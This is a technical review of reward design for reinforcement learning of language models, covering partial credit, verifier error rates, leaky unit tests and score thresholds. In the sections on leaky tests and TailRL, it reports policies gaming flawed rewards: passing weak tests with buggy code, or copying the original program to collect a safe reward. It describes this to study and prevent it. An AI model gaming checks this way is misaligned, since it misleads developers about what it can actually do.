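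Zheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose training maximizes the average reward R, minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(R/β). If R is the average of six pass/fail rewards, each with its own cut-off, this policy is the geometric mean of the six policies that would be best for each reward alone, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. Partial credit would thus combine the effects of the six pass/fail rewards. The researchers offer this only as an intuition, because their training runs had no such penalty.

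They also point out that neither partial-credit reward includes information about why a program failed. In another experiment, they put the failed program and a summary of its test results into a new prompt and trained on the model's attempts to do better. Pass@1 on all LiveCodeBench problems was 62.6%, compared with 61.2% when the model had the same number of extra attempts without that information. The gains were smaller and less consistent in their other settings.

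### How paying for mediocre answers can stall training

Another argument against partial credit applies even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a policy has only three possible answers to a question: a correct one, a mediocre one worth 0.6, and a wrong one worth nothing. It stores one adjustable number for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their total. On average, an update changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward.

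| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 1 | +0.45 | +0.0045 |
| Mediocre | 90% | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.0450 |
| Wrong | 9% | 0 | −0.55 | −0.0495 |

The correct answer has by far the highest advantage, but the policy produces the mediocre answer 90 times as often, so the mediocre answer gets ten times the push. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, an answer becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average. That average is 0.036, and the correct answer's push is below it, so the correct answer becomes less likely.

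If the mediocre answer receives no reward, the mean reward falls to 0.01. The correct answer's push is then 0.0099, above the weighted average of −0.0081, so its probability rises.

With partial credit, the correct answer's probability falls from 1% to about 0.5% and stops falling only when the wrong answer's probability is down to about 0.6%. Once only the correct and mediocre answers remain, the correct answer's probability p grows at a rate of 2(1 − m)p²(1 − p)², where m is the mediocre answer's reward. Growth is slow because p is small. Compared with m = 0, it is 2.5 times slower at m = 0.6 and ten times slower at m = 0.9. GRPO cancels the factor 1 − m when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this makes no difference in a group where all the answers are mediocre.

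An inaccurate reward can therefore train a policy faster than an accurate one. If the mediocre answer is worth 0.6, a checker that scores it 0 is inaccurate, but the policy learns to give the correct answer sooner. This works only if the policy sometimes finds the correct answer, because otherwise every answer scores 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from.

The example also assumes that each answer has its own number. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so making a mediocre answer more likely can also make the correct one more likely, especially if the two share most of their steps. In their probe, Li and colleagues found almost no such effect for programs that passed some of their tests.

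### Where graded rewards did better

Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, report a clear gain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moorings, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. After training it on 12,000 example programs, they compared two rewards for the reinforcement learning stage. One paid 1 if a program met all the engineering requirements and 0 otherwise. The other had four levels:

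- 0 if the code was invalid;
- 0.1 if the code was valid but did not run or did not deliver its files;
- 0.4 if it ran but failed an engineering check;
- 1 if it passed every check.

The model scored 46.77% on 665 test tasks before reinforcement learning, 46.47% after training with the pass/fail reward and 51.43% after training with the four-level reward. Of 438 usable groups, 142 contained more than one reward value under the four-level reward, compared with 118 under pass/fail.

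Those 24 extra groups contained no passing program, so their signal came from differences between failing programs. Of the 390 programs that earned partial credit, 363 earned 0.4 and only 27 earned 0.1, so the extra groups mostly contrasted a program that did not run properly with others that did. This would explain why the share of programs that run was 3.2 points higher than with the pass/fail reward, but it does not fully explain a 5-point rise in the share that meet every requirement.

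Another explanation is that the four-level reward made the updates gentler. The policy already passed 73% of the time in the first third of training, which meant many groups contained several passes and one near miss. Xue and colleagues subtracted the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with three passes, a fourth program that runs but fails a check therefore gets an advantage of −0.75 under pass/fail scoring and −0.45 under the four levels. Luck may also have contributed. Xue and colleagues trained only once with each reward, for 57 updates on 150 tasks with four programs per group. Their published margins of error come from testing the same trained models three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

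In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the value of partial credit depended on how they weighted the tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 7,400 programming problems and gave it up to four attempts at each, showing it the test results after every failure. The table gives pass@1 for three rewards.

| Benchmark | All-or-nothing | Share of tests passed | Reweighted tests |
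|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Plus | 91.23 | 91.69 | 92.31 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 60.91 | 59.45 | 62.12 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 43.32 | 43.49 | 45.18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.50 | 29.64 | 31.14 |
| CodeElo | 31.61 | 29.41 | 37.62 |

Scoring programs by the plain share of tests they passed gave worse results than all-or-nothing scoring on three of the five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of easy tests. In 53% of their training problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the untrained model's programs.

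To show how easy tests can dominate partial credit, the VeRPO paper describes a problem with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy and 5 hard ones. If the reward is the share of tests passed, A earns 0.82 and B earns 0.50. VeRPO gives a test less weight the more often the current policy passes it, then divides that weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty. With these weights, A earns about 0.14 and B about 0.41.

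Their account, in which easy tests distort training by raising the group's average reward, is incomplete. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward, so its effect disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. Easy tests matter when programs pass different numbers of them, as A and B do. It is also unclear whether B deserves the higher score, since it fails half of the easy tests.

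The full VeRPO method adds an all-or-nothing reward to the reweighted tests and scores 40.44% on CodeElo, a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Without the partial credit, it still scores 34.68%, about 3 points above the all-or-nothing baseline, so some of the gain came from other changes, such as a lower reward for solutions that took more attempts. The reweighted tests alone score 2.9 points higher than the version without partial credit on CodeElo, and 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so only the CodeElo difference looks large enough to take seriously. Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight but saw no gain. They fixed the weights before training, whereas VeRPO recalculates them for every group, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

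### Levels that a wrong answer reaches just as easily

Partial credit failed more clearly with the physics rewards described earlier. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and diagrams, using either the pass/fail reward or the one that gave small bonuses and deducted points for breaking conservation laws. After the same number of training steps, the model trained with the pass/fail reward scored higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth.

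The training set-up gave partial credit little chance to help, though. Yang first removed the prompts that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, and partial credit has the most to add on the never-solved ones. The comparison therefore shows that these bonuses did harm on prompts the model could already sometimes pass, partly because the model could receive the bonuses without getting the physics right.

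Short factual answers pose the same problem. If a designer replaced exact match with the fraction of words an answer shares with the key, "University of Oxford" would earn two-thirds of the credit when the key is "University of Cambridge", even though the model may have looked up the wrong person.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) combines an exact-match reward with finer feedback within each attempt. Its model answers questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter. A second component, the critic, is trained on the model's own attempts and estimates the chance of a correct final answer at any point. Each segment of an attempt, such as writing a query or extracting a fact from the results, gets an advantage equal to the change in that estimate. If a good query raises the chance from 40% to 70% and a careless extraction then lowers it to 20%, the query gets +0.3 and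 the extraction −0.5. If the final answer is still correct, the remaining change is +0.8. The changes then sum to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial estimate of 0.4.

In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and three training runs per condition, this method averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 40.9% when every segment was credited according to the final result. Moving the boundaries while keeping their number the same also lowered the average, to 43.6% with boundaries at line breaks and 42.2% with boundaries at random positions. Some of that loss arose because the moved boundaries no longer separated queries from extractions. Even so, the experiment suggests that intermediate feedback works better when it follows the real steps of a task.

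### A rule for the designer

These results suggest that partial credit helps when its levels are steps that every correct solution passes through. OceanCoder's levels fit this description well, because a program has to be valid before it can run, and has to run before it can produce the right forces and tensions. Partial credit based on the number of tests passed is less suitable, since a program can pass 84% of the tests with a method that will never pass the rest.

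Taken literally, though, the rule fails on two of the comparisons. Every correct program handles small inputs and so reaches the cut-offs that Zheng and colleagues used, but rewarding programs for reaching them did not raise the solve rate. Every correct physics solution has consistent units, but rewarding consistent units was worse than giving no credit for them. A slow program that handles small inputs may need a completely different algorithm to handle large ones, and a wrong solution with consistent units may need completely different physics.

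A stricter version would require that an answer at one level can be made correct by keeping what it has and fixing the rest. A simulation that runs with the wrong cable diameter meets this requirement, and a brute-force program usually doesn't. This version fits both results, but it is an interpretation made after they were known, and no experiment has varied this property alone. The best evidence that such levels help is OceanCoder's single short run. VeRPO is harder to explain, because its reweighted tests are not obviously steps, yet they did better than all-or-nothing scoring. Perhaps they did so because the tests that few programs pass are the ones that require the right algorithm.

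The evidence is also narrow. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the programming results come from competition problems with dozens of tests each. Partial credit could help more on long software projects, where a policy may make thousands of attempts without passing.

All-or-nothing scoring is the better default for a policy that already passes occasionally, since partial credit has rarely improved on it and can reinforce the wrong programs. If the policy almost never passes, a designer can check the proposed levels of partial credit before starting a long run. Li and colleagues' probe does this with only some failed answers, one correct answer per problem and a single small update. If rewarding the better failures does not make the correct answers more likely, the extra levels are probably not worth having.

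## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong before training on its verdicts

Commonly used verifiers produce false positives, false negatives or both. These errors can ruin a training run if the policy learns to exploit them. Errors it does not learn to exploit do less harm, and a designer can estimate that harm before training.

### Typical error rates

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely pass a wrong answer, but they fail many right ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, at least 99% of the answers these checkers passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86% to 93% of all right answers on average. On general science questions, the share of right answers passed fell to between 35% and 58%. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because their language, format or notation differed from the answer key. Four configurations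 of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically equivalent to the key.

Unit tests mostly err the other way and pass incorrect programs, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program should do. When researchers expanded the test suite of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to 80 times its size, pass@k fell by as much as 19% to 29%. But tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

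LLM judges lean towards passing answers, with exceptions. The table gives some rates from the survey. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer.

| Verifier | Answers judged | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
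| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Set with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last column is the Youden index, J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It equals the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass, so it is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes answers at random.

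### Why J scales the learning signal

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is J. If the policy's success rate is p, the average reward is FPR + J·p. Subtracting it gives the average advantages:

right answer: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J·p) = J(1 − p)

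wrong answer: FPR − (FPR + J·p) = −J·p

With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − p and −p. The errors therefore shrink both advantages by the factor J.

For example, suppose the policy succeeds 25% of the time and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Then J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the average reward is 0.275. After subtracting that average, right answers get 0.8 − 0.275 = +0.525 on average instead of +0.75, and wrong ones get 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175 instead of −0.25. Both are 70% of their size with a perfect verifier.

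A verifier can be useful even if most of the answers it passes are wrong. The LLM judge with a J of 0.50 passes 84% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, about 78% of the passing answers are wrong, because the policy writes so many wrong answers. But the update still favours right answers on average, because a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

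To estimate J, a designer can sample answers from the policy, have people or a stronger verifier label them, and compare the labels with the verdicts. With 50 right and 150 wrong answers and the error rates from the example, the estimate would be 0.7, give or take 0.12. The answers should come from the policy because the verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If the verdict comes from a threshold on a score, J also changes with the threshold.

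### Learning at positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole training run. For a policy that chooses between one right and one wrong answer, they showed that GRPO changes the success rate at a speed proportional to

J · p²(1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J sets the direction. The success rate rises towards 100% if J is above zero, stays put on average if J is zero and falls towards 0% if J is negative. On this account, noise with a positive J costs time but not final performance, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The result assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the success rate settles below 100%, and a smaller J leaves it lower.

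They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts at random and trained five times per setting, for 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
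| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction matches the theory in every row. The claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged remains untested, because the noisy runs stopped while they were still behind. The theory predicts slow unlearning at J = −0.1, but the model unlearned faster and lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that answers running past the length limit lowered the effective J further.

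In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives hurt training more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster convergence without false negatives, and the run without them did worse. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the result better. On a hard problem, false positives make the rewards vary more, so GRPO divides by a larger number. For example, on a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight, the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers falls to 33% of its noise-free size with false negatives alone and to 27% with false positives alone.

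### How many random flips a model tolerates

If a verifier flips each verdict with probability f, both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f. Flipping 20% of verdicts reduces J to 0.6, and flipping half of them reduces it to 0, so the verdicts provide no training signal.

Models often do better than you would expect from those numbers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main runs, they added errors by inverting the results of every program in some of the groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without added errors. It was 2 points below that score at 30% and substantially lower at 40% and above. These averages are imprecise because there were only 90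 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping single programs instead of whole groups did more harm. The table shows final scores with 10% noise.

| What was flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Whole groups | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
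| Single programs | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Single test results | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Apart from the first two rows, these figures come from one or two runs each, but there is a reason to expect the pattern. When 10% of groups are flipped as a whole, every advantage in those groups changes sign and the other 90% of groups keep the correct advantages, so on average 80% of the signal remains. If each program in a group of eight instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, 57% of groups contain at least one error. In a group with one correct program, a single false positive gives a wrong program the same advantage as the correct one.

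Error rates alone therefore don't determine what a model learns from. Suppose that, in each group, a verifier has a 10% chance of passing every wrong answer and an independent 10% chance of failing every right one, and otherwise makes no errors. Plesner and colleagues derive that right answers still score above wrong ones in 81% of groups, score below them in 1%, and score the same in 18%, which become zero-variance groups. If the verifier instead inverted every verdict in 10% of groups, the error rates and average signal would be the same, but ten times as many groups would have their comparisons reversed.

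Tolerance also varies by model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had their rewards flipped, and to 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted answer labels instead and found that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Llama on the same subjects and Qwen on graph problems got worse at 50% and above. A corrupted label is usually milder than a flipped reward, because it fails right answers but passes a wrong answer only if that answer matches the corrupted label.

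Qwen's most impressive results on mathematics may be weak evidence about verifiers. Random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1, possibly because the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains from noisy or random rewards don't carry over to the Llama and OLMo models, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models withstand bad rewards mainly on tasks that already suit them. The same tolerance may therefore not hold for another model or a newer task.

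### An experiment with leaky tests

Random flips also differ from real verifier errors because researchers usually draw new flips each time the model sees a problem, so the errors average out. A weak test suite that passes a wrong program will pass it every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what such persistent errors do. Zhang preregistered the experiment, writing down the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems with the same settings. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, each with a different random seed. Zhang then repeated the design with models from two other families, deepseek-coder-1.3b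 and Llama-3.2-1B.

In the Qwen runs, the arm trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other arm. On 292 held-out problems scored by the larger test suites, it finished 0.20 points behind. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The extra training reward therefore came from easier tests rather than a meaningful difference in programming ability.

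The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger suite, about 9% of all the programs sampled and 15% of those rewarded. Zhang classified each one under written rules. Real bugs accounted for 47.57%, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In the other cases the larger suite was at fault, for instance because it rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow or followed a different convention. Real bugs made up 45% of the cases in the DeepSeek runs and 63% in the Llama runs. A designer who counts every disagreement between two test suites as a bug may therefore overestimate the problem by a factor of two. Because the larger suite also made errors, the comparison was between two imperfect verifiers.

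J helps explain why the damage was small. About half of the sampled programs passed the larger suite, so measured against that suite, the original tests had a false-positive rate of roughly 18% and a J of about 0.8. But in 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger suite, so all the positive advantage went to false positives.

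Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs with real bugs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. In 9 of the 11 persistent cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common among their programs that passed the leaky tests as it was after training. Training apparently rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

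These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs. Training improved their scores by only about 2 points, so there was little gain to lose. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain. Zhang also ran 800-step versions with the DeepSeek and Llama models and found no growth in false positives, but a rise of four percentage points in the Llama runs would probably have gone undetected. The runs also reused the same 250 problems. A larger model on longer tasks has more ways to satisfy a weak test, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would learn to use them.

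### Finding the leaks before training

Zhang's audit predicted where the reward would leak. It needs a second, stronger test suite but no training:

1. Sample 16 programs per problem from the untrained model.
2. Run each program on both suites.
3. Among the programs that pass the original tests, compute the share that fail the stronger ones. This share is the problem's leakiness.

If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the stronger ones, the leakiness is 40%. Problems with higher leakiness tended to have a higher share of false positives among the programs rewarded during training. The rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80 for the Qwen model, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. For Qwen, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives on the 77 problems with measurable leaks, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

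A leakiness of zero is weak evidence when few programs pass. If four programs pass the original tests and none of them fails the stronger ones, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Training later revealed leaks in 74 problems where the audit had found none. Zhang also notes that the audit measures exposure to leaks, not the damage they cause. On held-out problems with measurable leaks, the arm trained with leaky tests finished 1.6 points behind the other arm with Qwen but 1.4 points ahead with DeepSeek.

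Fixing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives, so repairs needn't cover every suite. At this scale, the main benefit would be a training reward that developers can trust, since the stronger tests barely improved the model.

### Repairing verdicts and correcting for errors

When a rule-based checker fails too many right answers, the fix that takes the least compute is to recheck only the answers it rejects. TinyV, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey, sends them to a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. But the second verifier can introduce false positives, and the study didn't report how many. A more accurate verifier also doesn't always improve training much. xVerify was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it for the reward added only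 0.8 points.

A designer who knows the error rates can instead correct the reward by replacing each verdict with (verdict − FPR)/J. With the earlier rates of 10% and 20%, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

GRPO's normalization cancels this correction, as it does any change to the two values of a pass/fail reward, so the designer has to apply the correction to the advantages after normalization. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, dividing by J only raises the learning rate and magnifies both signal and noise. Correction helps more when error rates differ between prompts or answer formats. One version needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a small verifier. In a test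 where the checker rejected certain formats, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Learning only from trusted failures

Sometimes a designer can trust the rejections but not the passes. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, while one that passes three tests may or may not be right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how lopsided this can be with answers from Qwen3-4B:

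| Benchmark | Verifier | Rejected answers that were wrong | Passed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO | A few public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checking itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely but never rewards a pass. It limits the penalty in two ways. First, the penalty on an answer fades once the policy gives it a lower probability than a reference copy of the model does. Second, NOPO multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed. If two of eight answers pass, the six rejected ones get a quarter of the full penalty, and if none pass, the group has no effect. Without the second limit, the policy could move from one set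 of failures to another.

On average over five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO with the same verdicts reached 48.9%. The picture changes with the number of attempts, as these results for CodeContests show:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
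| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

The public tests never fail a correct program and reject 91.3% of wrong ones, so J is 0.91. With J that high, we would expect GRPO to improve first-attempt results, and it does, by 12 points. NOPO gives up most of that gain but solves more problems when allowed many attempts. To use those solutions, someone has to pick the right program out of sixteen or 512. Xu and colleagues scored the attempts with correctness checks that the method assumes are missing during training. A user who has only the same few public tests may not be able to tell which program to keep.

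## Setting the threshold on a reward model's or judge's score

When a scorer returns a number, the designer's choice of threshold τ determines the error rates of the pass/fail reward. Raising τ fails more wrong answers but also more right ones. The best threshold depends on how the training method uses the pass/fail results, so it can differ between GRPO and rejection sampling even with the same reward model.

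### One set of scores, different training methods

Suppose a reward model's scores average 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap heavily. The policy answers correctly 10% of the time.

| τ | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Passing answers that are right | J / √(q(1 − q)) | J / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
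| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 16% | 0.34 | 26% | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.24 | 34% | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 0.06 | 54% | 0.55 | 4.9 |

J, the gap between the two pass rates, peaks at τ = 0.5, where the two curves cross. The share of passing answers that are right keeps rising with τ.

In the last two columns, q is the share of all answers that pass. A small rise in the success rate p raises q by J times as much. Training methods scale that signal differently:

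- An algorithm that only subtracts the group mean leaves it at J, which is largest at τ = 0.5.
- GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)). With large groups, the result peaks near τ = 1.1.
- Rejection sampling climbs the logarithm of q, which divides J by q. The result keeps growing as τ rises.

Collecting 1,000 passing answers for rejection sampling would take about 2,900 samples at a threshold of τ = 0.5, 11,000 at 1.5 and 82,000 at 2.5. A model that imitated the passing answers perfectly would be right 20%, 34% or 54% of the time, respectively. A designer who has enough compute for the sampling therefore has reason to set a high threshold.

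GRPO can't use such a high threshold because it needs both passes and fails in the same small group. With eight answers per group, 47% of groups contain no pass at τ = 1.5, and 3% contain none at τ = 0.5. Allowing for this, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 0.73 at τ = 0.5, 0.72 at τ = 1.0 and 0.57 at τ = 1.5. The best threshold is about 0.75.

The case for a high threshold also depends on scores following the bell curves far from the middle. Suppose 1% of the wrong answers fool the reward model and score around 4. At τ = 3.5, the share of passing answers that are right falls from 75% to 9%, because almost no other answers score that high. Before raising the threshold for rejection sampling, a designer should have someone check a sample of the top-scoring answers.

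In this example, GRPO would do better without a threshold. Using the raw scores would make the gap between right and wrong answers 0.96, which is larger than any threshold gives. A threshold makes more sense when differences among high scores are misleading, which is also why some designers cap a reward model's score.

To choose τ, a designer can label a sample of answers and calculate J at each candidate threshold. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used an equivalent method for a game-playing agent whose progress a vision-language model scored. It calculated balanced accuracy on 2,000 labelled video clips. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so it peaks at the same threshold as J. With the best threshold, 0.5, the agent took an average of 357,000 steps to reach an 80% success rate, compared with 537,000 with the raw score. This is weak evidence for thresholds in language model training because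 there were only three runs per setting, the raw-score figure has a margin of 143,000 steps, and the score decided which past experiences the agent replayed instead of serving as its reward.

### What a pass/fail reward encourages near the threshold

A pass/fail reward depends only on whether a score crosses the threshold τ. Suppose a policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training could raise every score by 0.1. The average raw score would rise by 0.1 wherever it started, but the pass rate would rise by 4 percentage points if the average was exactly at τ, 2.5 points if it was one unit below, and 0.05 points if it was three units below. The gain in pass rate is roughly proportional to the number of answers close to τ, so a policy whose answers nearly all score far above τ also has almost nothing to gain.

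The threshold also changes how much risk is worth taking. If the average score is one unit below τ, 16% of answers pass. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 raises this to 31% without improving the average. Even if the average falls to 1.5 units below τ, 23% of answers pass with a standard deviation of 2. A pass/fail reward therefore favours the riskier way of answering, while the raw score favours the one with the higher average.

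When the average score is above the threshold τ, the pass/fail reward favours less variable scores, the reverse of what happens below it. With an average one unit above τ, 84% of answers pass if the standard deviation is 1 and 69% if it is 2. An approach that averages 1.5 units above τ with a standard deviation of 2 passes 77% of the time, so it earns less reward than the approach with an average one unit above τ and a standard deviation of 1.

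Gambling below the threshold is attractive partly because a risky attempt that fails scores no lower than a cautious one that fails. A fixed reward for "I don't know", like the one in Zheng, Xu and colleagues' *DiSRouter* (2025), gives the policy a safe alternative, so attempting an answer raises its expected reward only if the chance of success is high enough. Gambling is sometimes useful, because a wide spread of scores helps a user who can sample many answers and keep the best, provided the scores are accurate. The spread is less useful if it comes from a judge that marks erratically.

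All of this follows from arithmetic. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a trained model's scores cluster just above the threshold, or whether the model takes more risks when its scores are below it.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained models to locate objects in images, rewarding a pass if the predicted region overlapped the correct one by more than a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75. The models did well at the threshold used in training but much worse at stricter ones, and drawing more samples did not close the gap. This fits the prediction that a pass/fail reward gives no incentive to improve an answer that already passes, though it doesn't show bunching.

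Their alternative, TailRL, uses every threshold at once. It maximizes the average of the logarithms of the pass rates at all thresholds, whereas partial credit maximizes the average of the pass rates themselves. Taking logarithms gives more weight to thresholds the policy rarely reaches. For each threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that exceed that threshold. In the earlier group of eight programs, six share the credit for thresholds up to 30%, and program A alone gets the credit for those between 90% and 100%. After subtracting the mean, A receives 51% of the upward push, compared with 37% under GRPO with partial credit.

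TailRL helped most when a policy could make many attempts. In one experiment, a model rewrote slow programs and earned the speedup as its reward, or 0 if the new program failed a test. Copying the original always earned 1, and models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying. So a model trained on a graded reward can also learn to play safe if ambitious attempts often earn nothing. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times faster than the original. On a task of clicking the right part of a screen, the methods were within a few points of each other on the first attempt, and TailRL pulled ahead only with more attempts.

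### Experiments with different cut-offs

A threshold that is too high can stop training almost completely. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied several reward rules to the same 6,000 answers from a training run. Only 21 answers, or 0.35%, received any reward under the pass/fail rule, against 62% under a reward proportional to the judge's score. The run had 1,000 steps with six answers each, so under the pass/fail rule the model would have learned nothing in at least 979 steps. The comparison did not test how well a model would have learned from each reward.

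Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, trained models with four thresholds. Their agent asks a user to compare pairs of films and estimates how much the user values each film attribute. It gets a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity between its estimate and the user's true preferences exceeds the threshold. A perfect match has a similarity of 1. The table shows the share of test cases that passed, with and without T³, a method that ends a training episode once the agent stops making progress.

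| Similarity threshold | PPO | PPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| 0.88 | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| 0.95 | 4.3% | 3.7% |

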